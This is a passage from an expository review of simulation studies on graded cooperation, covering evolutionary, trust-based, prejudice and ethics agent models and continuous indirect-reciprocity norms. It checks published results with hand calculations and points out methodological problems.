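A different copying rule gave different results. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024), agents on a grid compared themselves with one random neighbour and were very likely to copy that neighbour if it had scored higher. The payoffs made the interpolated formula linear. Binary and graded agents could both sustain cooperation only while the cost of giving was below about 12% of the benefit, so graded choice made little difference.

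Si and colleagues then added bots that never changed their strategy. In the binary version, 90% of the bots always cooperated. Graded bots always gave 0.9, and mixed bots cooperated 90% of the time. When the cost was low enough for cooperation to survive without bots, adding them reduced cooperation among ordinary binary and graded agents, because defectors beside a bot earned a lot from its steady help and others copied them. Among mixed agents, the bots increased cooperation. A mixed bot sometimes earned a high score by defecting, and a neighbour who copied it then cooperated 90% of the time.

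This benefit depends on agents judging a strategy by one round's results. If they averaged scores over many rounds before copying, luck would matter less, and mixed strategies should behave more like graded ones.

### Curved benefits on a grid

The shape of the payoffs can also make graded choice matter. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, studied agents who invest in a common pot with their four neighbours. Investors share in the benefit they create, so the game differs from the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma. In each update, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill its place, with higher scorers more likely to succeed.

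When benefits were linear, investment rose to the maximum if the ratio of benefit to cost was above about 3.6, and otherwise fell to zero. The binary version of the game has the same outcomes. When each extra unit of investment added less benefit than the last, investment settled at an intermediate level, about 0.53 in one example. When benefits appeared only after total investment passed a high threshold, investment rose or fell depending on where it started. In simulations on a grid of 100 by 100 agents, investment evolved as the analysis predicted for linear and diminishing benefits.

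### Groups that play against their neighbours

In Efferson and colleagues' model, cooperation made a group richer and so helped it win contests. Ispolatov and colleagues removed this advantage by making groups play the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. A cooperative group bears a cost to help its neighbours, as a cooperative individual does to help other members of the group.

Their main simulations have 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals arranged in a ring. Individuals inherit a cooperation level, which mutations can change slightly, and play everyone else in their group. Those with higher payoffs reproduce faster, so cooperation within each group declines towards zero. The decline is faster when payoffs have a stronger effect on births and when cooperation levels vary more within the group.

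A group's level in the game between groups is the average of its members' levels. Its payoff is B times the average level of its two neighbours, minus C times its own level, with B = 2.5 and C = 1. These payoffs can affect which groups split and which die out. When a group splits, one half stays and the other replaces a neighbouring group. The split is random, so the two halves usually have slightly different average levels.

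The program can update the ring in two orders. In birth-death updating, it chooses a group from the whole ring to split, then chooses which neighbour the new group replaces. In death-birth updating, it chooses a group from the whole ring to die, then chooses which neighbour splits to fill the gap. Each choice can be random or depend on payoffs.

For example, suppose every group on one side of a border has a level of 0.6 and every group on the other side has 0.4.

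| Group | Levels of its neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, away from the border | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.6, at the border | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, at the border | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.4, away from the border | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.60 |

Under the first rule, payoffs affect only which group splits, and the new group replaces a random neighbour. The groups earning 0.90 split most often, but they replace only other groups at 0.6. The border moves only when a group beside it splits, and the 0.4 groups there earn more than the 0.6 groups, so cooperation retreats. Biologists call this the cancellation effect, because cooperators compete mainly with cooperators they have helped. In the simulations, cooperation declined under this rule even when the researchers turned off selection within groups.

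Now suppose that the new group replaces whichever neighbour has the lower payoff. The border can then move only in favour of cooperation. When the 0.6 group at the border splits, its neighbours have payoffs of 0.90 and 0.85, so the new group replaces the 0.4 group. When the 0.4 group at the border splits, its neighbours have payoffs of 0.65 and 0.60, so the new group replaces another 0.4 group.

Death-birth updating has the same effect if the neighbour with the higher payoff fills the gap. When the 0.4 group at the border dies, the neighbour at 0.6 has 0.65 points and the neighbour at 0.4 has 0.60, so the more cooperative neighbour replaces it. When the 0.6 group at the border dies, another 0.6 group replaces it. In both cases, the example works only if B is more than twice C.

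Selection across the whole ring can hinder cooperation. Under death-birth updating, cooperation advances when the 0.4 group at the border dies, but its payoff of 0.85 makes its death unlikely if the program targets low scorers. In the simulations, death-birth updating produced the most cooperation when the program chose the dying group at random. Without selection among neighbours, cooperation disappeared under both update orders.

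Cooperation was somewhat higher overall with birth-death updating, and selection across the ring sometimes raised it. When selection within groups was relatively strong and the two halves of a split group differed little, cooperation was highest if better-performing groups were moderately more likely to split. This helped offset the decline in cooperation inside each group. Making the halves differ more also raised cooperation, because it increased the variation that selection between groups could act on.

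The main findings also held on a square grid of 2,500 groups, where each group had four neighbours and B was 4.5. Average cooperation was 0.59 and fell to 0.51 when the researchers doubled the strength of selection within groups.

The simulations started with an average level of about 0.5, so they show that cooperation can persist under these rules, but not that it can grow from near zero. The result also depends more on the update rule than on graded choice. In the border example, levels of 1 and 0 would give the same outcome as 0.6 and 0.4. Even if individuals could only cooperate or defect, a group containing both types would have an intermediate average. Ispolatov and colleagues did not simulate individuals limited to those two choices, so the effect of graded choice remains unknown.

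## Simulated societies where trust sets the level of cooperation

In some simulations, all agents follow the same rule throughout, and only their opinions of each other change. Strategies that earn more don't spread through copying or reproduction, as they do in evolving populations. An agent's opinion of another is a form of trust, and it sets how much the agent expects to receive when they meet. Each agent gives roughly what it expects, so one that expects 0.7 gives about 0.7.

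Shrisha Rao and colleagues in Bangalore have built several of these societies to study egocentric bias, prejudice and ethics. Payoffs in their models mostly record how well agents do. An agent that loses points by trusting too much does not try giving less. Cooperation also rises with trust because the programmers wrote that rule into the models. The simulations can still show which agents prosper under the rule and how opinions spread through a group.

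### From memories to a cooperation level

Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Rao set out the basic design in *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents*. They wanted to model people's tendency to rely too heavily on their own views. Each agent belongs to a faction and has some friends within it.

When agent A meets agent B, A starts with its own opinion of B, the average of the cooperation levels B chose in their most recent encounters. If A remembers three encounters in which B chose 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its opinion of B is 0.6.

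A then asks its friends for their opinions of B and weights each one using a bell curve centred on A's own opinion. A friend who agrees with A counts most, and the weight falls smoothly as the disagreement grows. Many earlier opinion models instead used a cut-off, giving full weight to every opinion within a set limit and ignoring the rest.

The width of the curve is A's doubt about B divided by A's base egocentricity, which never changes. With a base egocentricity of 4 and a doubt of 1, a friend whose opinion differs from A's by 0.3 counts about half as much as A itself. That friend counts 6% as much as A if the doubt falls to 0.5, and 84% as much if it rises to 2.

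Next, A blends the result with its faction's shared memory, which holds the members' average opinion of each agent in the society. A number called faction alignment sets the proportions, from 0, where A ignores the shared memory, to 1, where A uses only the shared memory. A then cooperates at the resulting level.

After the encounter, A compares B's level with a satisfaction threshold of at least 0.5. If B gave more than the threshold, A's doubt about B falls by a fixed amount, and otherwise it rises. When its doubt rises, A relies more on its friends next time. None of this applies between friends, who always give each other 1.

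Without the friends and the faction, an agent that follows this rule plays much like tit for tat with a longer memory. Two agents who start with opinions of 0.5 will give each other 0.5 for the rest of the run. Consulting others need not change this, because a true average always lies between the lowest and highest opinions that go into it. A society that starts at 0.5 therefore can't reach 0.8 by averaging, so the starting opinions largely determine how much everyone earns.

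### Weights that do not add up to 1

The published formula takes its weights from the heights of a bell curve, which generally don't add up to 1, so the result is not a true average. Suppose A's opinion of B is 0.6, two friends hold opinions of 0.5 and 0.8, and A's doubt is 1. The table shows A's opinion before A consults the shared memory, first with the weights as printed and then with those weights rescaled to add up to 1.

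| Base egocentricity | Sum of the weights | Opinion as printed | Opinion after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 2.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 6.95 | 4.04 | 0.58 |

Opinions of 2.62 and 4.04 are meaningless in a game where the highest cooperation level is 1. The program may rescale the weights or cap the result at 1, but the paper mentions neither, and its algorithm listing uses the same weights as its formula.

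Whether the program cuts results off at 1 affects the findings. If it does, an agent with a base egocentricity of 10 and a doubt of 1 will cooperate fully with anyone it expects to give more than about 0.25, even if it has no friends. A more egocentric agent would then just be more generous, and so would an agent with more friends, because each friend adds to the sum.

### Moderate egocentricity and larger factions

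To study egocentricity, Sreenivas and Rao simulated 500 agents of three types in equal numbers. Partisan agents followed the full procedure and belonged to five factions. Individual trust-based agents, which had no friends or factions, recorded each encounter as a success or a failure and set their level of cooperation to the partner's success rate. The remaining agents played a suspicious version of tit for tat, which gives nothing in the first encounter.

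When the researchers varied base egocentricity from 1 to 10, payoffs were highest at intermediate values, but all the averages lay between 47,050 and 47,400 points, a spread of less than 1%. The researchers described intermediate agents as performing much better and saw this as agreeing with the conventional wisdom that neither overconfidence nor low self-esteem brings benefits. They reported neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. Because the difference is so small and the weights may not work as intended, the result is weak evidence about egocentricity in the model and even weaker evidence about people.

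The gaps between the types were much larger. Partisan agents earned about 1.9 points per encounter, trust-based agents about 1.7 and suspicious tit-for-tat agents about 1.35. Some of this difference comes from the choice of rivals. Two suspicious tit-for-tat agents both open at 0 and copy each other forever, so they earn 1 point each time. A trust-based agent with a threshold of 0.7 counts every encounter with a partner who always gives 0.6 as a failure, and eventually gives that partner nothing. Partisan agents differ from trust-based ones in having friends, a shared memory and a record of exact levels. No experiment removed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them helped.

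Sreenivas and Rao also reported that larger factions did better. In a society of 1,300 agents, half of them partisan, faction sizes ranged from 10 to 225. Average payoffs rose with faction size from roughly 129,000 to 138,000 points, or about 7%. The researchers compared the shared memory to a broadcast network, whose value is said to grow in proportion to its audience. The increase in payoffs was far less than proportional, since the largest faction was more than 22 times the size of the smallest.

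The rule about friends could by itself produce part of the increase. A faction of z members can have up to z²/8 friendships, so each member can have up to z/4 friends on average, or about 56 in a faction of 225 and two or three in a faction of 10. Because the program pairs agents at random, a member of the largest faction could meet a friend in about 4.3% of its encounters, compared with 0.2% in the smallest. Two friends earn 3 points each when they meet. If agents average about 1.9 points in other encounters, the extra friends raise the average payoff by about 2%, which is nearly a third of the reported increase.

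The rest could come from the shared memory or from the weights. These payoffs imply that each agent met every other agent roughly 50 times, so it had plenty of its own experience for most of the run, and the faction could add new information mainly near the start. If the program used the weights as printed, they would add up to more than 20 for an agent with 56 friends and a base egocentricity of 1, and almost any opinion would then lead to full cooperation.

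In another experiment, partisan payoffs fell by up to 3.5% when a society of 200 agents was split into 100 factions instead of 10. The loss of friends could account for only about half a percentage point of that drop, which suggests that friends are not the whole explanation. A run with rescaled weights, in which friends shared opinions but set their cooperation levels like everyone else, would separate the remaining causes.

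### Prejudice between groups

*Modelling prejudice and its effect on societal prosperity* (Mohan, Verma and Rao, 2022) uses a similar society to study who gains and loses when some groups distrust others. The society has 1,000 agents in factions of 20, and each faction belongs to one of two or more groups. An agent can remember up to ten encounters with each partner. It sets its level of cooperation by taking a weighted average of its own opinion and its faction's, without using a bell curve.

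A prejudiced agent multiplies its opinion of anyone from a group it dislikes by 1 − p, where p is its prejudice against that group. With an opinion of 0.5 and a prejudice of 0.5, it gives 0.25. Its faction discounts opinions in the same way. Prejudice starts at 0.5 on average and varies between agents. It rises by 0.005 when the agent scores more than 2 points in an encounter with the disliked group, on the reasoning that its prejudice has been rewarding, and falls by 0.005 when the agent scores less than 1.5.

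Each run had 100,000 encounters between random pairs of agents, and the results for each setting are averages over ten runs. The more agents in a group were prejudiced, the better the group did relative to an unprejudiced one, but society as a whole did worse. With five groups of 200 agents, the average total payoff was 448 points when nobody was prejudiced, and it fell step by step to 359 as one group after another became prejudiced.

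### Reworking the prejudice results by hand

The interpolated payoff reproduces these totals almost exactly, without any simulation. Every encounter involves two of the 1,000 agents, so 100,000 encounters give each agent about 200. Mohan and colleagues do not state the agents' initial opinion of strangers, but 0.5 fits well. A total of 448 points over 200 encounters averages 2.24 per encounter, and two agents who both give 0.5 earn 2.25 each.

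If opinions stay at 0.5 and every prejudiced agent has a prejudice of 0.5 against all groups but its own, there are only three kinds of encounter.

| Encounter | Levels | Payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prejudice involved | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Prejudiced agent and unprejudiced outsider | 0.25 and 0.5 | 2.625 and 1.375 | 2.00 |
| Two prejudiced agents from different groups | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.69 and 1.69 | 1.69 |

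When one of the five groups is prejudiced, about 32% of encounters pair one of its members with an outsider. The average payoff is then 0.68 × 2.25 + 0.32 × 2.00 = 2.17 points, or 434 over 200 encounters. The same method gives the other rows of the next table.

A second version of the calculation accounts for changes in prejudice. An agent meets about 40 members of each other group during a run. Against an unprejudiced outsider who gives 0.5, a prejudiced agent earns at least 2.25 points however small its prejudice is, so every such encounter raises its prejudice. The increase reaches 0.2 by the end of the run and averages 0.1 over the run. When both agents are prejudiced, they typically earn about 1.69 points, which lies between the two thresholds, so the calculation leaves their prejudice at 0.5.

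| Prejudiced groups | Simulation | By hand, prejudice fixed | By hand, prejudice rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 448 | 450 | 450 |
| 1 | 429 | 434 | 431 |
| 2 | 411 | 417 | 412 |
| 3 | 393 | 399 | 394 |
| 4 | 375 | 380 | 377 |
| 5 | 359 | 360 | 360 |

The simpler version is off by at most 6 points, and the second by at most 2. Neither includes memory of past partners or learning from the faction. The fall in prosperity therefore follows from the payoff formula, the starting opinion and the amount of prejudice that the programmers put in.

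The gain to prejudiced groups also follows directly from the payoffs, because a prejudiced agent gives less to partners who have not adjusted their own cooperation in response. In a society of two equal groups, one of them wholly prejudiced, half of each agent's encounters are with outsiders. With prejudice fixed at 0.5, members of the prejudiced group average 2.44 points per encounter and members of the other group average 1.81.

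Mohan and colleagues also asked whether prejudice only holds outsiders back or promotes the in-group as well. They set up ten groups, five unprejudiced and five prejudiced against one to five of the others. Unprejudiced groups prospered more when fewer groups were prejudiced against them (a slope of 1.73), and prejudiced groups prospered more when they were prejudiced against more groups (a slope of 0.70). They concluded that prejudice implicitly promotes the in-group, even when it affects only the treatment of outsiders.

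The formula offers a simpler explanation. Against a partner who gives 0.5, withholding one unit of help adds 1.5 points to an agent's own payoff and takes 3.5 from the partner's. The partner's loss is 2.3 times the agent's gain, close to the ratio of 2.5 between the two reported slopes. Members of a prejudiced group never give one another extra help, so the apparent promotion of their own group is what they gain by giving less to outsiders.

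Group size works in a similar way. The researchers found that when both groups were prejudiced, members of the larger one prospered more. If one group is nine times the size of the other, an agent in the majority meets outsiders in 10% of its encounters, while one in the minority meets them in 90%. At a prejudice of 0.5, the majority averages 2.19 points and the minority 1.74. If only the minority is prejudiced, it averages 2.59 and the majority 2.16, which agrees with the finding that a prejudiced minority stays ahead even at this ratio.

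The hand calculation fits the results for "renegades" less well. Mohan and colleagues introduced these agents, who are prejudiced against their own group instead of outsiders. When renegades made up 10% of one of two mutually prejudiced groups, that group's prosperity fell by 6.5% relative to the other, and at 20% it fell by 12.7%. The hand calculation gives falls of only 4.4% and 8.5%.

The renegades also became less prejudiced over time, which the researchers attribute to conflicting prejudices within the group. But under the update rule, a renegade's prejudice should rise when it gives less to a group member at 0.5, because it earns more than 2 points. Some other part of the program must be responsible for the decline, which the payoff formula does not predict.

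### Too few encounters for reciprocity

The hand calculation can leave out memory because agents rarely meet the same partner twice. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, so 100,000 encounters average 0.2 per pair, and about 91% of them are first meetings. The program's memory, which holds ten encounters per partner, stays nearly empty. An agent's faction has more experience, but even 20 members together meet any given outsider only about four times in a run.

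Read literally, Mohan and colleagues' formula for an opinion averages the agent's own past levels of cooperation, not its partner's. This is probably a slip in the notation. Opinions matter little in this model because agents rarely meet the same partner again, so either version would give much the same totals.

A quick check on any simulation meant to study reciprocity or personal trust is to divide the number of encounters by the number of pairs. The 2019 experiments on factions pass this check, with about 50 encounters per pair. The prejudice model would need about 5 million encounters to reach ten per pair, 50 times as many as the researchers ran.

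A longer run could change the main finding. Suppose an unprejudiced agent learns that a prejudiced partner gives it 0.25, and responds by giving 0.25. The partner's opinion of the agent falls to 0.25, and its prejudice of 0.5 halves that, so it gives only 0.125. The unprejudiced agent then lowers what it gives to match, and cooperation between them heads towards zero. Averaging over ten encounters would slow the decline but not stop it.

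When cooperation reaches its lowest level, both agents earn 1 point. The prejudiced agent no longer gets the 2.625 points it earned from a trusting stranger, and it earns less than the 2.25 points that two unprejudiced agents each earn. By then, payoffs below 1.5 would be reducing its prejudice, but cooperation would not recover because neither agent ever gives more than it expects to receive. In two equal groups, the prejudiced group's advantage would therefore shrink while the loss to society grew. This is a prediction from the rules, which other researchers could test using the public code.

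Mohan and colleagues see support for their results in Henri Tajfel's experiments of around 1970. Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds and asked them to award money to other boys. The boys favoured their own group and often tried to widen the gap between the groups, even when this meant less money for their own. But Tajfel's boys developed prejudice without any prior reason for it, whereas the simulated agents are prejudiced from the start. The agents also gain personally from discriminating, while the boys were awarding money to others. The similar outcomes therefore do not show that the same process produced them.

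### Ethics, theft and reputation

Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society* (2020), placed agents on a grid where each plays only its neighbours, so the same pairs meet many times. The payoff is linear, with B = 5 and C = 2. Every agent begins with an opinion of 0.5 about every other. To set its level of cooperation with a partner, an agent averages its neighbours' opinions of that partner, using weights that add up to 1 and are larger for neighbours it has a higher opinion of. The agent does not use its own opinion of the partner, so its level depends on the partner's reputation among the neighbours and not on trust.

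After each game, an agent's opinion of its partner rises by 0.004 if the partner gave more than 0.5 and falls by 0.004 otherwise. Hegde and colleagues base this change on virtue ethics, which concerns the act itself. A second change, based on utilitarianism, is about consequences. It adds 0.002 if the two payoffs total more than zero and subtracts 0.002 otherwise. With these payoffs, the total is three times the combined amount the two agents give, so it is positive unless both give nothing. The utilitarian change therefore raises opinions after almost every encounter, whoever the partner is.

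An agent's ethics directly affect what it does in the 5% of turns when it can donate 20 units to a neighbour or steal 20 from one, but not how it plays the graded game. An agent with an ethics level of 0.9 donates on 90% of these occasions and steals on 10%. The news then reaches 80% of the population, whose opinion of the agent rises after a donation and falls by more than that after a theft.

Less ethical agents were richer at first but much poorer by the end of 1,500 rounds. The researchers thought this confirmed that unethical conduct brings short-term gains and long-term losses. When agents could donate and steal, the richest and poorest finished about 4,000 units apart, compared with about 500 in runs without donations and thefts.

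A rough calculation explains the turning point. In the runs plotted over time, a theft lowered the opinion of everyone who heard of it by 0.05. Since 80% hear of it, a thief's reputation among its neighbours falls by 0.04 on average, and each later partner gives it 0.04 less. At 5 points per unit, the thief loses 0.2 points per encounter, so it has lost its 20 units after 100 encounters, or about 50 rounds. If the penalty were 0.001, losing the 20 units would take 5,000 encounters, but an agent has only about 3,000 in the whole run, so theft would be worthwhile.

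Hegde and colleagues found the same dependence in their simulations. The more strongly opinions reacted to donations and thefts, the sooner unethical agents fell behind. Unethical agents had a strong incentive to become ethical in societies that rewarded good acts more than they punished bad ones, whereas in societies that did the opposite, they might do better in the short term by becoming even less ethical. No agent changes its level of ethics, so these incentives come from comparing agents with different levels.

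The rule also lowers an agent's reputation for giving little to a thief, a difficulty that more elaborate reputation rules try to avoid.

### Trust as a choice of partner

Trust can also affect whom an agent plays with, while something else sets how much the agent cooperates. Birk (2001) modeled trust this way in *Learning to Trust*, using a public goods game with graded investments and groups of ten.

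Birk's 100 agents carry labels, which mean nothing at the start. An agent's trust in a label is its preference for sharing a group with agents who display it. To form a group, the program picks one agent at random and adds others one by one, favouring those whose labels the existing members trust. The group plays 50 games before the program forms new groups. Agents can change their labels, so an agent that cheats can display a label that others have come to trust.

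Each agent has several strategies for deciding how much to invest. With some it always invests nothing, and with others it invests slightly less than the group's last average. With one called "justified snobism", it invests slightly more than that average if it lost no points in the last game, and otherwise matches the average. Agents keep a running score for each strategy and each label, and usually choose those that have scored well. They learn only from their own results, not by copying one another.

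Average cooperation rose from its starting level, so trust and cooperation developed together even though neither determined the other. But once most agents had settled on justified snobism and a few trusted labels, an agent that by chance tried a selfish strategy behind a trusted label earned a great deal and tried it again. Others discovered this too, and cooperation sometimes broke down. As selfish agents became common, there was less goodwill to exploit, and cooperation recovered.

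In Birk's earlier evolutionary version, justified snobism and trust in one label became dominant and stable. Selfish strategies could die out in that version, whereas a learning agent never deletes them from its repertoire. The later paper shows that a trusting society can collapse and recover, which a rule tying cooperation directly to trust tends to hide. It does not compare its results with groups formed at random, so it does not show how much the labels contributed.

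### Later models of opinion and cooperation

Rao's group also applied its approach to mood. In *Analyzing the Effects of Memory Biases and Mood Disorders*, Sreenivas and Rao (2020) gave agents different memories for happy and sad episodes and different levels of willingness to take part. Compared with rational agents, manic agents earned much more, bipolar agents slightly more and depressed agents much less. Willingness to take part complicates the comparison because, if payoffs are never negative, as with 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that joins more encounters collects more points even when it gains nothing from its memory. Payoff per encounter would be a fairer measure of the effect of mood.

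Nakamura's recent model uses the interpolated payoff with the same four values as Rao's, but it derives an agent's level of cooperation from the internal state of a network. A final function keeps that level between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem with the bell-curve weights.

*Gossip Agents* (2026) is about how reputations spread. In Rao's factions, every member can see the shared average as soon as others contribute to it. The gossiping agents instead form opinions by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' opinions in a network whose links change. News of a defection can therefore take time to reach an agent, and the agent's position in the network affects what it hears.

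In *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas*, Davidson, Zino and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason to act against their opinions. Each agent holds an opinion about whether it prefers to cooperate or defect, and chooses one of the two in a public goods game. Agents take turns updating both their opinion and their move to maximize a payoff that combines earnings from the game with social influence on opinions. Davidson and colleagues worked out when a population can settle on either full cooperation or full defection, and when it always ends in defection. Rao's agents cannot act against their opinions, because an agent that thinks well of its partner has to give accordingly, even if it would earn more by giving less.

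## Reputation when both conduct and standing are graded

Hegde and colleagues' rule penalises agents for giving little even to a thief. Other models avoid this by letting the judgment depend on who receives the gift.

### The two rules of a reputation model

An observer uses an assessment rule to rate a donor's standing from 0 (bad) to 1 (good) based on the donor's conduct. A donor uses an action rule to choose how much to cooperate based on the recipient's standing. Researchers call the two rules together a social norm.

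The simplest assessment rule, Image Scoring, depends only on how much the donor gave. Under Simple Standing, giving little is bad only when the recipient is in good standing. Stern Judging also treats generosity towards a recipient in bad standing as bad.

If conduct and standing can each take only two values, there are 4,096 possible norms that depend on the donor's act and both agents' standing. The biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight, now called the leading eight or L1 to L8, that sustain cooperation against every rival action rule when all observers share the same opinions. The eight include Simple Standing (L3) and Stern Judging (L6), but not Image Scoring.

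Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, extended the leading eight to graded conduct and standing by interpolating between the binary cases. If a donor gives g to a recipient whose standing is s, the observer's new rating of the donor is

- Image Scoring: g
- Simple Standing: 1 − s(1 − g)
- Stern Judging: sg + (1 − s)(1 − g).

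With all three, the action rule is to give an amount equal to the recipient's standing.

### One round with three agents

Suppose Ann is the donor, Ben is the recipient and Cleo watches. Ann and Cleo both rate Ben at 0.4. The payoff is linear with B = 3 and C = 1, so when Ann follows the action rule and gives 0.4, she loses 0.4 points and Ben gains 1.2. Cleo then replaces her old rating of Ann with a new one, which is the amount she will give Ann if they meet next. The table shows the new rating, along with two variations.

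| Assessment rule | Ann gives 0.4 | Ann gives 1 instead | Ann gives 0.4, but Cleo rates Ben at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Simple Standing | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Stern Judging | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Under Image Scoring, Ann's standing falls to Ben's level if she holds back from him. By giving Ben the full amount, she would give up 0.6 more points but receive 1.8 more from Cleo, so she has no reason to hold back, and Ben can go on giving little. Under Simple Standing, most of Ann's shortfall doesn't count against her. Under Stern Judging, Ann gets a lower rating for giving Ben the full amount than for holding back.

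In the last column, Cleo did not see Ben's earlier stinginess, so she mistakes Ann's restraint for meanness. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, an observer who agrees with Ann about Ben would rate Ann higher than Cleo does, so disagreement about one agent leads to disagreement about another.

### Reputation in evolved play with several levels

In *How important is your reputation in a multi-agent environment*, Yao and Darwen tested reputation in evolving populations with several, or even continuous, levels of cooperation. The extra levels had made cooperation less likely. Standing was much coarser than conduct. Baranski, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues report in *The Impact of Group Reputation in Multiagent Environments* that each player's tag started at 0 and could afterwards only be −1 or 1. Such a tag can separate generous players from stingy ones but cannot record how generous a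 player is.

In *Influence of Reputation on Resistance against Bad Agents*, Knops and Yorke-Smith report that reputation reduced mutual defection in shorter games. Short games may benefit because a cautious start loses a larger share of the possible points. In the four-level game described earlier, two players who open at 1/3, move to 2/3 and then cooperate fully each earn 2, 3 and then 4 points per round. Each loses 3 points compared with full cooperation throughout, which is 15% of the total in a five-round game but less than 1% in a 100-round game. A player who already knows that its partner is cooperative can skip the cautious steps.

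Chong and Yao returned to the problem in *Multiple choices and reputation in multiagent interactions* (2007), arguing that intermediate moves are hard to interpret. A partner who gives 2/3 may be inviting more cooperation or quietly taking advantage, and strategies that cannot distinguish the two tend to evolve towards lower levels of cooperation, which pay more in the short term.

In their model, a strategy could respond to moves in the current game and to its partner's reputation score, which reflected the partner's choices in past games, including those with other players. Cooperation could evolve despite the extra choices when strategies used these scores to predict a new partner's behaviour and cooperate from the first move.

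The scores had to be accurate, which depended on how often the program updated them and how it carried over games from earlier generations. Evolution makes it difficult to keep scores accurate. If a new agent inherits its parent's score, that score may be wrong because mutation has changed the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts with no score, its first partners have no information about how it is likely to behave.

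Baranski and colleagues combined binary moves with graded standing. An agent's score was the share of its past moves that were cooperative, rounded to the nearest tenth, and a neighbour cooperated only if this score reached the neighbour's threshold. When the cost of cooperating was two thirds of the benefit, cooperation averaged between 72% and 95% over the last 100 generations, depending on the starting scores and thresholds. Cooperation was 14% in an earlier model without reputation.

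In another variant, each group had one shared score, somewhat like the faction memories in Rao's models. Cooperation rose between groups but fell within them. Cooperative agents lost standing if their group contained many defectors, while defectors in a cooperative group gained it.

### When giving slightly less is unprofitable

A two-valued tag may not register a small reduction in giving. Lee and colleagues studied when such a reduction benefits the donor, using a model of a large population where standing and conduct are both continuous. In each round, a random donor gives to a random recipient, and every other agent sees this with probability q and privately updates its opinion of the donor.

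The population starts with everyone in perfect standing and giving 1. A mutant then gives slightly less, or judges others slightly more harshly and gives less as a result. The mutant earns less than the residents if

b/c > (1 − Aₓ) / (A_y B_y).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b and c | The benefit and cost of a full unit of help, elsewhere written B and C |
| A_y | The standing a donor loses per unit held back from a recipient in good standing |
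| B_y | The amount donors hold back per unit of standing the recipient has lost |
| Aₓ | The share of a donor's lost standing that carries over into the next assessment |

For example, suppose b = 2, c = 1 and a mutant gives 0.9. It saves 0.1 points each time it is the donor. Under Simple Standing, A_y and B_y are both 1 and Aₓ is 0, so the mutant's standing falls by 0.1. Others then give it 0.1 less, and it loses 0.2 points. In general, the mutant loses more than it saves whenever b exceeds c.

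If A_y and B_y were both 0.5, the mutant's standing would fall by 0.05 and others would give it only 0.025 less. It would lose 0.05 points as a result but still come out ahead. To prevent this, b would have to be more than four times c. If half of any lost standing also carried over to the next assessment, the mutant's loss would build up to twice as much, and b would only have to be more than twice c.

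This is the C/B threshold for direct reciprocity under the linear payoff, except that the return comes from third parties.

The condition also requires that a loss of standing not perpetuate itself. This means that Aₓ + A_z and Aₓ + A_y Bₓ must both be below 1, where A_z measures how much a full gift's rating depends on the recipient's standing, and Bₓ measures how much a donor's gift depends on the donor's own standing. Stern Judging fails the first inequality because its A_z is 1.

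An older condition for Image Scoring requires q, the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, to exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b. In the continuous model, q affects only how quickly opinions settle. Lee and colleagues tested this with 50 agents, setting q to 0.4 and c/b to 0.5, which violates the older condition. Half the agents used Simple Standing, and the other half rated a full gift slightly lower than Simple Standing does. The harsher agents earned less than the others, even with 10% errors in both perceiving and giving.

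The harsher agents fell behind once the number of rounds was some tens of times the number of agents. They fell behind this quickly partly because about 40% of the population learns of each gift in this model.

In another test, with A_y and B_y both at 0.9, the formula predicted a threshold of about 1.23, and the simulations matched this when observers made no errors. Errors raised the threshold, and did so more when fewer agents saw each gift.

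The result holds only near full cooperation. When everyone gives 1, the maximum, mutants can only give less. If everyone gave 0.6 and giving slightly less were unprofitable, giving slightly more would usually be profitable, so the population would not stay at 0.6.

The condition also covers only small changes to a norm, so a norm that meets it could still lose to a very different one. In a population containing L1 and L8, for example, L1 did better only when it was in the majority.

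The approximation fails for the leading eight when mutants are a sizeable share of the population, even for small changes. Lee and colleagues therefore used 0.9 instead of 1 in the threshold test. *Second-order effects of mutation in continuous indirect reciprocity* (2023) extends the theory to address this problem.

### Why withholding help must sometimes count as good

Image Scoring and Simple Standing have the same values of Aₓ, A_y, A_z, Bₓ and B_y, so the first theory could not distinguish them. *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2022) therefore includes the next terms in the approximation and examines whether a population in which everyone follows the same norm recovers from errors of judgment.

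Suppose errors have lowered everyone's standing to 0.9, so everyone gives 0.9. The table shows the standing that each rule then assigns.

| Assessment rule | New standing | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.90 | None |
| Simple Standing | 0.91 | Rises by 0.01 |
| Stern Judging | 0.82 | Falls by 0.08 |

Under Image Scoring, donors who give 0.1 less than the full amount to a recipient with a standing of 0.9 lose 0.1 of their own standing, so the population's standing never recovers. Simple Standing excuses a tenth of this shortfall because the recipient is a tenth below perfect standing. This small allowance for justified punishment lets the population recover. Stern Judging marks donors down once for giving less than 1 and again for giving so much to someone below perfect standing.

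When average standing is below perfect by a small amount e, each round of assessments under Simple Standing raises it by about e², so recovery slows as the shortfall shrinks. Halving a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 10 rounds, and halving it again takes about 20 more. Continuing errors are therefore a serious problem. If they lower standing by 0.01 per round, the population settles about 0.1 below perfect standing, where the gain of 0.1² equals the loss.

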